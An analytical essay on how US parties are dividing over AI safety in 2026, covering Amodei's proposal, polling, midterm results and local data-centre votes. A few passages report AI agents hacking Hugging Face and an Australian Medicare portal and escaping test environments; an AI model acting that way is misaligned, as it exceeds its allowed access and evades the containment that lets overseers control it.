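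Other writers on the left distrust the alarm about AI. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the companies may want a slowdown because they are spending their investors' money so quickly, and ask why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. If this view prevailed among Democrats, the party could be hostile to AI companies without adopting AI safety as its cause.

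Leicht thinks technology investors on the right are in a weaker position than they appear. The Christian right brings Republicans many voters, but software engineers are few, and most live in a state that Republicans won't win. The investors offer money and expertise, and in return they get their way on matters that few voters follow. Leicht uses this to explain why David Sacks, Trump's main adviser on AI, has attacked safety advocates more than he has attacked populists, who are more hostile to technology. Republicans had "no AI safety senators", so attacking safety advocates started no fight inside the party, whereas attacking people who worried about jobs or children would have.

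This argument fits 2025 well, but Houchin and other Republicans had taken up catastrophic risk by the summer of 2026. It also implies that the investors should lose influence as more voters notice AI. The Tea Party activists who oppose data centres have a group called Humans First, which is some evidence of strain, but people familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence at the White House.

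The factions disagree over whether AI should be a party issue. The safety groups are trying to prevent it, while the left-wing populists want Democrats to lead the fight against the industry. Under Karol's theory, in which parties take up issues to win or keep groups, the populists have the advantage because teachers' unions are already important to Democrats. Neither party depends on the safety groups, so the groups can bargain with both, but neither party has much to lose by disappointing them.

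Companies and their leaders can also support more than one faction's goals. Brockman helps fund the technology right's campaign network, yet on 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes their proposal alongside a more detailed one that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the same day.

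### The dispute over Amodei's proposal

In September Amodei had called for slower development of frontier AI, and several rivals supported him. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined what a law might contain:

- compulsory assessments of a model's risks;
- testing and outside audits;
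- independent evaluators working inside the companies;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one;
- government power to block dangerous training or releases.

The waiting period is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

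Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. His argument is that fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and assessments cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion and all of it at one that brings in $10 million. Sacks wrote that big laboratories could absorb such costs but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

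The FRONTIER Act largely exempts small developers, and Sacks has come close to accepting such an exemption. In October he criticised another bill, which he said Anthropic had written and which counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. He expected that threshold to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. But he also said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

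A law that covered only the biggest developers would be easier to pass, but it would miss some of the risk because small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry especially about models that people can download and alter, which can end up with few safeguards.

Sacks and Amodei disagree about whether to leave safety to developers, as well as about where to draw the line. In September Sacks said that it was up to developers to make their technology safe, and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Amodei wants the law to bind every company, including those that would not act voluntarily.

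Their quarrel is also partly personal. In August Sacks had accused Anthropic of frightening the government into rules that would help the company, as Fortune (2026) reported, and had called its ambitions "hubristic". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative National Review that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". That overstates the industry's resistance, since Altman and Brockman proposed limits of their own that day, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

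Some of Amodei's critics on the left share Sacks's suspicion of his motives. Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He concluded that the industry should not regulate itself, whereas Sacks's conclusion was that Anthropic's rules would hurt start-ups. The November proposal partly meets Karpf's objection because it asks Congress to write binding rules, but Anthropic would still have had a large part in designing them.

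The argument over AI safety is among companies, advisers and commentators more than between Democrats and Republicans. Politicians in both parties have reason to keep their distance from the people making the proposals. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who had become a political liability. By early December, Congress had not voted on Amodei's plan.

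### Between the parties or within them?

Mathur's figures suggest that party accounts for roughly 31% of the disagreement in Congress. This estimate scores critical members −1, mixed members 0 and positive members +1. It takes her approximate percentages at their limits, so that 70% of Republicans are positive and 15% critical, and 15% of Democrats are positive and 60% critical. The average Republican then scores +0.55 and the average Democrat −0.45. The variance within each party is about 0.55, and the difference between the parties adds about 0.25, which is 31% of the total of 0.80. If only 10% of Republicans are critical and 10% of Democrats are positive, the figure rises to about 40%.

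By that measure, members differ more within their parties than between them, but a vote could change this quickly. Members with mixed views would have to pick a side when they voted. If they all sided with the majority of their party, at least 85% of Republicans would vote one way and at least 85% of Democrats the other. Party leaders could sharply divide the parties on AI without changing anyone's mind, by holding a vote on which they expected members to follow the party line.

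How the parties divide would depend heavily on the subject of the vote. On whether Washington should override state laws, the deepest disagreement is among Republicans, with Trump and Sacks on one side and Roy, Greene and DeSantis on the other. Most Democrats want to protect state laws, although Trahan and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, were willing to trade some of them away in July. Some members of both parties already agree on audits and incident reports for the largest developers.

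On AI safety itself, the parties differ most clearly over whether rules should be binding. Trump has favoured voluntary promises, while Democrats have been quicker to ask for binding rules and have passed them in the states they run. Hawley and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act show that some Republicans would also accept binding rules, but it isn't clear how many would do so against Trump's wishes.

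Carmines and Stimson's method of measuring the parties' positions from votes in Congress would not yet work for AI safety, because neither chamber has held a party-line vote on a law to prevent AI catastrophes. Statements by members of Congress and the laws of three Democratic states suggest that the parties have begun to divide, but the dispute in Congress has so far been mostly about federal power over the states.

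## What voters think and what the 2026 midterms showed

If Carmines and Stimson are right that politicians divide over an issue before voters do, voters in 2026 would be expected to worry about AI without yet disagreeing about it by party. Pollsters found this on most questions. The elections of 3 November are harder to interpret. Democrats won both chambers of Congress after a campaign full of advertisements about data centres, and by the next day commentators were arguing over whether AI had changed any votes.

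### Worry in both parties

Political Wire's *One Issue Uniting Democrats and Republicans* (2026) quotes a May New York Times article that called growing unease about AI common ground between the parties. GZERO Media's figures fit that description, with the two parties almost equally concerned. Worry about jobs is also widespread. In February, the Republican polling firm Cygnal (2026) found that 62% of voters thought AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, while 9% thought it creates more.

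The parties seem to be separating on AI and the environment. A September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that Democrats accounted for much of the increase, so the partisan gap on this question has probably grown. Democrats already worried more about the climate, and some of them may simply see AI as another source of pollution, which Carmines and Stimson would call an organic extension of an old dispute.

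Opposition to data centres also rose quickly, from 49% in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61% in the summer, according to PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. People object more when the building is closer. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40–40 on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% opposed them in their own town. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects these results, dozens of other polls and the returns from local ballot measures.

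Lundry also gives the party breakdown from the CBS News exit poll, in which 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community. Majorities of both parties were on the same side, despite a gap of 25 points between them. If we score opposition as 1 and anything else as 0, and treat the parties as equal in size, the variance within the parties averages about 0.174 and the difference between them adds about 0.016. Party then accounts for roughly 8% of the disagreement among Democratic and Republican voters, compared with the 31% estimated earlier for attitudes to AI in Congress.

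The 25-point gap does not measure opinion on AI safety. In the polls that Penta summarised, the partisan gaps on safety reviews and data centre siting were each less than half as large, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on who asks and how.

### Which party people trust

Worried voters also need to see a difference between the parties. Earlier polls found Americans unsure which party to trust on AI, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026). In October surveys of four swing districts in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, Democrats led by seven to 10 points on holding AI executives accountable. Carmines and Stimson's comparable figure for civil rights in 1960 was 1.4 points, so by that standard the difference is already visible.

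There are reasons to discount the Democratic lead in these surveys. A Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, paid for them and was about to spend $4 million on advertisements attacking the four Republican incumbents over AI. Voters who trust Democrats to be tough on executives may also not know which party wants safety tests. Climate Power, a climate campaign group, reported a larger Democratic lead of 21 points among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But that lead was on data centres, and Climate Power is also an advocacy group.

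Voters in NBC's exit polls also preferred Democrats on the economy and almost every other issue (Knox 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*). After the election, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026, *The Receipts*) asked 3,000 midterm voters which party had focused more on various issues. Democrats led by 21 points on healthcare, 20 on the cost of living and 9 on jobs and the economy. Their lead of 7 to 10 points on AI executives is not unusual beside these, though the comparison is rough because the questions and samples differ. Much of the Democrats' advantage on AI may come from being a popular opposition party, and it could disappear when they become unpopular in turn.

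Voters who saw little difference between the parties on AI safety were arguably right. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster, on five subjects. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Mathur's labels for NOTUS showed a clearer split, but she recorded general attitudes to AI.

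### Why Democrats won

By the morning after the election, Democrats had gained seven Senate seats, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). In its survey of about 79,500 voters, women, who were 53% of the electorate, backed Democrats in the House election by 58% to 40%, and men split evenly. Including the small number of other voters, this implies that Democrats won the national House vote by roughly 54% to 44%. Democrats also won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, with candidates who had taken hard lines on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

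Most analysts attributed the result to prices and Donald Trump. The economic issues that helped him win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026, according to CBS News (2026). PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by him. Xu and colleagues asked people to pick the five issues that most affected their vote, and 60% picked inflation and the cost of living. Jobs and the economy came second at 39%. Immigration was sixth at 30%, and AI was not in the top six.

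Still, some Democrats who campaigned against data centres beat Republican incumbents. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran advertisements about "Data Center Darline" and beat Senator Darline Graham, who had received $4.5 million from AI interests.

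Newsweek argued from such cases that the most pro-AI lawmakers were the most likely to lose. In its count on the day after the election, 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were AI boosters. But that proportion means little without knowing how many House Republicans were boosters before the election. Mathur labelled roughly 70% of Republicans in Congress positive about AI. If the same share of House Republicans were boosters, 15 losers picked at random would include 10 or 11 boosters on average, and 13 or more about one time in eight. Republicans in swing seats might also differ from the rest of the party in ways unrelated to AI.

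However, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it hard for a Democrat to stand out by opposing them. Some evidence supports this. Abbott and Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, and Husted himself sponsored a bill to keep their costs off household electricity bills. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to advertise on the subject.

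If Reason's explanation is correct, the parties converged on the popular position, much as Geer would predict. Convergence helps opponents of data centres, but it removes the opposed positions that a lasting party issue needs. However, the two parties' records in Congress remained far apart, and Trump kept praising data centres.

### The AI money and the AI candidates

The pro-AI network Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that super PACs affiliated with it and with Public First, a rival network that supports AI safeguards, then spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, or about $1 million a race. Super PACs are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of the candidates. The total covers only these super PACs and does not separate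 the two sides' spending.

Their television and digital advertisements mostly avoided AI, so voters could have seen many of them without learning where either party stood on it. Leading the Future also supported candidates from both parties, and a network that wants allies in whichever party wins has little reason to present one of them as the party of AI safety.

According to Newsweek's figures, Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, nearly three times the two AI networks' total spending. If viewers learned anything about the parties and AI from paid advertising in 2026, it was probably that Democrats opposed data centres. Elon Musk was by far the biggest donor of the midterms, giving more than $400 million, but his money went into a much broader Republican campaign, so counting it as spending on AI policy would be misleading.

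Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Leading the Future's best-known target, Alex Bores, lost to Micah Lasher in the June Democratic primary for Jerry Nadler's open House seat in New York's 12th district. But Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and supported a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Since both men supported the law, the result doesn't show whether Democratic voters in the district cared about it. Bores had been polling in single digits before the network began attacking him, so the attacks may have helped him by making him better known.

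Other candidates offered a clearer choice on AI. In Colorado's 8th district the Democrat Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored the first comprehensive state AI bill, defeated the Republican Gabe Evans, whom Newsweek had classed as an AI booster. Colorado's law was not mainly about AI safety, though, and Democrats were winning swing districts across the country. Tomorrow Together attacked four House Republicans for supporting a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws. At least two of them, Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, lost. Many Republicans who were not attacked this way also lost, so these defeats are weak evidence of the issue's power.

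In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed went further than most candidates, calling for a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. According to Curi, he explicitly tied AI to jobs and affordability. This makes his support hard to interpret, because voters could agree with him about jobs without ever thinking about superintelligence.

A week after the election, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* said that the midterms had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that their position on AI helped them win. The midterms would also have favoured candidates who backed cheaper healthcare, because both groups were mostly Democrats.

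### The local votes on data centres

Voters in dozens of towns, townships and counties decided directly on data centres. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 local measures, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Lundry used a wider list and counted 46 wins out of 47. Opponents' only loss in both counts was in Harwood, North Dakota.

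The margins were wide. Across Lundry's 47 measures, about 73% of some 260,000 votes went to the restricting side. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents had petitioned against the rezoning of 546 acres, the developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, and about 80% of voters still turned out to overturn the decision—or rather, about 80% of those who voted did so. How people voted depended on what the ballot asked:

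| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rules that do not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

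The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, made large data centres post a bond before seeking a tax break, and 87% supported it.

The last row of the table may matter most for AI safety. Harwood's voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. Many AI safety proposals are also procedural rules, requiring audits, risk assessments and reports. Lundry thinks people vote against a data centre they can picture but divide closely over a procedure. In Adams's terms, a building at the edge of town is an easier issue than an audit. But five small local votes are weak evidence, and large majorities in national polls support AI safety rules in the abstract.

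These results don't represent national opinion, because measures reach the ballot mostly where somebody is already angry enough to put them there. The 260,000 votes are also few compared with the more than 9.5 million that ABC News counted in the Texas Senate race alone.

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said after the election that there was not much difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that voted to restrict data centres. CBS found majorities against a local data centre in urban, suburban and rural areas. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed one near them while voting overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Those Republicans could vote against the data centre and for their party on the same day, so a landslide in a local measure is not good evidence that anyone is changing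 party.

### Why one poll found 56% and another 1%

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Shortly after the election, Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" in his firm's poll of what drove people's votes. Both numbers can be right because the polls asked different questions.

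NBC let voters rate each issue separately, so a voter could call every issue a major factor. Corruption in government was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74%, immigration enforcement for 73%, and AI and data centres for 56%. These percentages add up to 382, so the average voter called almost four of the five issues crucial or major. AI and data centres ranked last among these five.

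Buchanan's word "option" suggests that Cygnal gave people a list and counted one choice from each person. A year earlier, Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025) reported results in that form, as the share of people who named each issue as their top concern, and the leading issue, inflation and the economy, reached only 23%. When each person gets one choice, the shares add up to 100%, and an issue that matters a little to many people can end up with almost nothing.

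Suppose a voter in Ohio cares most about grocery prices, then corruption, then the data centre planned for a field near her house. On NBC's form, she can call all three major factors. On a form like Cygnal's, she chooses only groceries, so her concern about the data centre doesn't appear in the results.

Other surveys fall between these two, and their order follows the wording closely:

| Survey | What it asked voters to do | Result for AI or data centres |
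|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Rate how far each issue was a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | Rate the issue's importance | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot.ai, first half of sample | Say how much candidates' positions influenced their vote | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot.ai, second half of sample | Say first whether those positions influenced it at all | 33% influenced |
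| TrueDot.ai | Name the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC poll, October | Name the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal | Choose what drove their vote | 1% |

About a quarter of AP's voters said "crucial", as did 23% of NBC's. Most of the apparent disagreement between the AP and NBC figures comes from whether "major" answers are also counted.

TrueDot's split sample is the best evidence on the effect of question wording because it holds nearly everything else constant. At the end of October, the firm interviewed 1,952 registered voters and divided them in half at random. It asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first gave the other half a chance to say that those positions had not influenced their vote at all. The results differed by 24 points, and with about 976 people in each half, chance would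 rarely produce a difference of more than four or five points. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but that does not explain why the same survey also produced a high one.

Three percent is a low number, but Reason's article fairly objects that almost nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024. Voters' main worry about data centres is the electricity bill, so some of them may have chosen the cost of living when a pollster allowed only one answer. The same overlap makes the high numbers less convincing, because a voter who sees data centres as a cause of high bills can tell NBC that they are a major factor while in practice being a cost-of-living voter.

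Neither kind of question measures concern about AI safety alone. Lundry describes the NBC item as "AI and data centers", while Reason and CBS News, writing about exit polls with similar results, say "AI data centers". In TrueDot's survey, 23% said their main worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, and 15% chose harms from AI itself. If the same proportions held among the 33% who said data centres had influenced their vote, worry about harms from AI influenced about 5% of voters. That group would include people worried about jobs, privacy or children.

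A small group can still decide a close election. Brown led Husted by about 223,000 votes in ABC News' count, so the two would have tied if about 112,000 of Brown's voters, or 2.6% of the votes the two received, had chosen Husted. The 3% who named data centres as their top issue could have made the difference if all of them would otherwise have voted for Husted, but that is very unlikely. CBS News (2026) reported that opponents of local data centres voted for Brown, and many of them were surely Democrats who would have voted for him anyway. To count the voters whose choice data centres changed, a pollster would need to know how the same people would have voted without the issue, and none of these surveys can show that.

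Cygnal described the same electorate in two ways. In August, its *What Is a Populist?* (2026) listed data centres among five forces shaping the midterm electorate, but in November the firm reported the 1%. In the same post-election polling, respondents included AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries that Democrats should crack down on. Many voters therefore wanted action against AI companies but did not vote on that basis, which is roughly what one would expect of a popular issue with low salience.

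### Did places move apart?

Key's New England towns moved apart in 1928 but together in the 1890s. Four Senate races for which ABC News gave detailed counts the next morning allow a crude version of the same test. The table compares each race with the state's 2024 presidential result. A minus sign means the Democrat trailed.

| State | Democratic lead, president 2024 | Democratic lead, Senate 2026 | Change |
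|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | −14 points | +12 points | 26 points |
| Georgia | −2 points | +18 points | 20 points |
| Ohio | −11 points | +5 points | 16 points |
| Maine | +7 points | +8 points | 1 point |

All four moved towards the Democrats. The shifts differed a lot in size, probably in large part because of the individual candidates. Georgia's Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, was defending his seat, and in Maine the Democrat had to beat Susan Collins, a Republican with almost 30 years in the Senate. Four states are weaker evidence than hundreds of towns, but they look more like the 1890s than like 1928. So do the local measures, where opposition to data centres won in both Republican and Democratic areas. If AI were creating a new division between the parties, places where people fear it should move one way and places that profit from it the other, and there is no sign of that here.

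Age is the one division that might qualify. In ABC News' figures, the Democratic share of the House vote falls steadily with age, from 76% among voters under 25 to 56% among those in their 40s and 48% among those 65 or over. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) also reports that young voters were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to support Trump in 2024.

But AI does not seem to be the reason. Navigator Research's *Blue Wave 2026* (2026), based on the same survey as Xu and colleagues' report, found that Generation Z gave Democrats 68% of its House votes but held less progressive views on AI than older generations did. Navigator is a progressive group, so "progressive" presumably means the side it prefers on each question. If AI had been drawing young people to the Democrats, one would expect them to hold more progressive views on it than older generations. A minority of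 young voters may still have cared a great deal about AI without this showing in the average.

Key also asked whether a party's gains came from converts or from new voters. Both seem to have helped Democrats in 2026. Xu and colleagues describe Trump defectors, who voted for him in 2024 and for at least one Democrat in 2026, and newcomers, who voted for neither Trump nor Kamala Harris in 2024 but for at least one Democrat in 2026. The defectors' strongest reasons for supporting Democrats included Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and the price of groceries and fuel. Among the newcomers, 43% put healthcare in their top five issues. Defectors also agreed with the progressive side on 15 of the 17 issues in the survey, according to Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026). But people may adopt a party's opinions after voting for it, as Carsey and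 Layman found, so this agreement is not evidence of why the defectors switched.

### Why one election can't show that a change will last

Key needed later elections to see that New Hampshire's Democratic surge of 1932 was temporary. Similarly, even a well-designed poll from November 2026 cannot show whether AI safety has become a lasting party issue without the results of 2028 and 2030.

A good part of the 2026 shift may fade. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* that Trump's approval was 30% in early October and that 44% of registered voters saw their vote as one against him. The Constitution bars him from running again in 2028. Republicans who stayed at home or voted Democratic because of him may come back once he is gone, as some of Key's Republicans seem to have done after the Depression. Others may not, especially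 if they have begun to think of themselves as Democrats.

The enthusiasm gap between the parties' supporters can also reverse quickly. Kiley and colleagues found that 78% of people backing a Democratic House candidate thought it really mattered which party won Congress, nine points more than among people backing a Republican. At a similar stage before the 2022 midterms, Republican supporters led on that question by four points.

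Local opposition to data centres may fade where it has succeeded, because once a town has banned them, its residents can go back to choosing candidates on other grounds. The issue could last much longer in places where companies keep looking for land.

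## The argument for a sudden realignment over AI

The 2026 midterms gave little sign that AI safety was changing anyone's party, but someone who expects a sudden realignment can answer that the event that would cause one has not happened yet. In November 1892 the Democrats won the presidency and both houses of Congress. A financial panic began within months, and in 1894 the party started a decline that lasted a generation. Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

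1. A shock makes AI safety the leading issue for voters.
2. Voters hold one party responsible.
3. The parties take opposed positions on what to do.
4. Many people switch party or start voting because of it.
5. Later events keep the new division in place.

The argument depends on all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had a 70% chance of coming true once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The 70% is only an illustration, but an argument with this many steps needs strong evidence for each.

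### The argument from speed

The main reason to expect a sudden realignment is the pace of the technology. AI companies release new models every few months, and an official who has to decide whether to block a dangerous one can't wait for a new generation of voters. If the parties disagree about such decisions, people who can already vote will have to take sides. Generational replacement won't do much soon. Even if one party won 60% of the newcomers and half of everyone else, it would have only 50.3% of the electorate at the end of 2028. Any sudden realignment would therefore have to come from conversion or mobilisation.

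But fast decisions need not involve voters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 23 July House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The midterms were more than three months away, and most people voted on other issues. A crisis in early 2027 would be almost two years old by the next presidential election.

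Speed could also work against a realignment. Key's critical elections produced lasting divisions among voters, but the issues in dispute over AI may keep changing. People who took sides over data centres in 2026 could have different allies in 2028 if the dispute is then about AI agents.

### What earlier shocks did to the parties

The panic of 1893 is the best precedent for a sudden realignment. Key lists bank failures, bankrupt railways, unemployment and strikes among its effects. In the 1894 midterms the Democrats lost more than 100 House seats, and both Democratic governors elected in New England in 1892 were out of office.

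The Depression followed the same pattern with the parties reversed. Republicans controlled the presidency and Congress when the stock market crashed in October 1929, and voters removed them from power in the elections of 1930 and 1932. Scholars disagree about what voters wanted. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punished the party in office for the collapse and rewarded Franklin Roosevelt for the recovery, with little thought for policy.

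Caughey, Dougal and Schickler (2020), in *Policy and Performance in the New Deal Realignment*, tested that view with opinion polls from 1936 to 1952. They agreed that Roosevelt did better where incomes were growing, at least outside the South. But among people who had voted the same way in 1932, those who backed Roosevelt in 1936 were 18 points more likely than those who backed his Republican opponent to approve of the new old-age insurance programme. They concluded that the economy caused much of the early shift, and that support for Roosevelt's policies helped to decide who "remained a Democrat when the Democratic tide receded".

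Some people may have approved of the programme only because they already liked Roosevelt, but a second result makes it less likely that this fully explains their support. The liberalism of a state's public around 1940 predicts the state's presidential vote 70 years later at least as well as it predicts the 1940 vote. Temporary enthusiasm for Roosevelt would be unlikely to produce such a lasting pattern.

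Caughey and colleagues note that the sharpest policy dispute of the 1932 campaign was over Prohibition, so many voters left the Republicans before the parties had taken opposite sides on the New Deal. The five premises therefore need not come true in the order listed. An AI disaster could first lead voters to remove the party in power. The winners could then pass AI safety laws that the losers opposed, and those laws might keep their new voters loyal. This seems to me the most plausible route to a critical election over AI, though it would not be very sudden, since the Democrats' landslide of 1936 came about seven years after the crash.

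Other shocks changed opinions without changing the party coalitions. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In national polls, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979. President Carter, a Democrat, did not turn against nuclear power. Ronald Reagan also supported it, and he carried Pennsylvania in 1980.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% in about two weeks. Congress authorised the use of force with one vote against in the House and none in the Senate. The parties divided a year later over Iraq, when House Democrats voted 126 to 81 against the war and House Republicans voted 215 to 6 for it. The Republicans gained seats in the 2002 midterms and lost control of both chambers in 2006.

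The public divided by party over Covid-19 within weeks. In a Pew Research Center survey from mid-March 2020, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called the virus a major threat to public health. By July the figures were 85% and 46%. Politicians still agreed on some things, and the Senate passed a huge relief bill by 96 to 0 in late March. But Trump had spent weeks playing down the danger, so voters knew where he stood without a vote in Congress. Still, few votes moved between the parties. Trump won 46.1% of the vote in 2016 and 46.8% in 2020.

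| Shock | Control of Washington | Did the parties oppose each other over it? | Lasting change in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic of 1893 | Democrats held everything | Yes, over money and tariffs | Towards the Republicans |
| Depression, from 1929 | Republicans held everything | Yes, over the New Deal from 1933 | Towards the Democrats |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Democrats held everything | Hardly | None visible |
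| September 11, 2001 | Republican president, split Congress | Only later, over Iraq | None clear; Republican gains had gone by 2006 |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Republican president, split Congress | Yes, within weeks | None clear |

The shocks that divided the parties had remedies that burdened people and involved an older dispute about what government should do. Fighting the Depression required taxes and federal programmes, and fighting Covid-19 required closing businesses and schools. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, regulators could tighten the rules for a few dozen plants while asking little of anyone else. After September 11 the enemy was foreign, and the parties divided when the government proposed an expensive war that people could reasonably reject.

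Lasting changes in the vote came only with the two economic crises, which each hurt millions of people for years while one party held all of Washington. Five famous cases that also differed in other ways can't establish a rule, but they suggest which AI shocks to watch. A hack that a company can fix would resemble Three Mile Island. If the government had to switch off models that people relied on for their work, the argument could look more like the one over Covid-19. Years of mass unemployment that voters blamed on AI would come closest to the Depression, although they would be voting about jobs, and the winning party might never mention catastrophic risk.

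### Have the incidents of 2026 moved anyone?

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). There is little reason to think the breach influenced American voters, who were not its victims. Members of Congress talked instead about the breach at Hugging Face.

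Lawmakers responded quickly to OpenAI's hacking incident, and their response was mostly bipartisan. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, includes a requirement that companies report incidents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

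There was one sign of division between the parties. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two letters in August that asked the companies to explain how their agents had escaped from test environments. All 51 signers were Democrats. Such letters take little effort, and members often collect signatures only from their own party, but 51 is about a quarter of the House Democrats.

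Voters barely reacted. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found in May that 1% of likely voters in competitive House districts named AI as Congress's top priority. NBC's figure in October, after the hacks, was 3%, but the questions and samples differ, so even that small rise may not be real. Five days before the election, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, which gives an idea of how far AI would have to rise.

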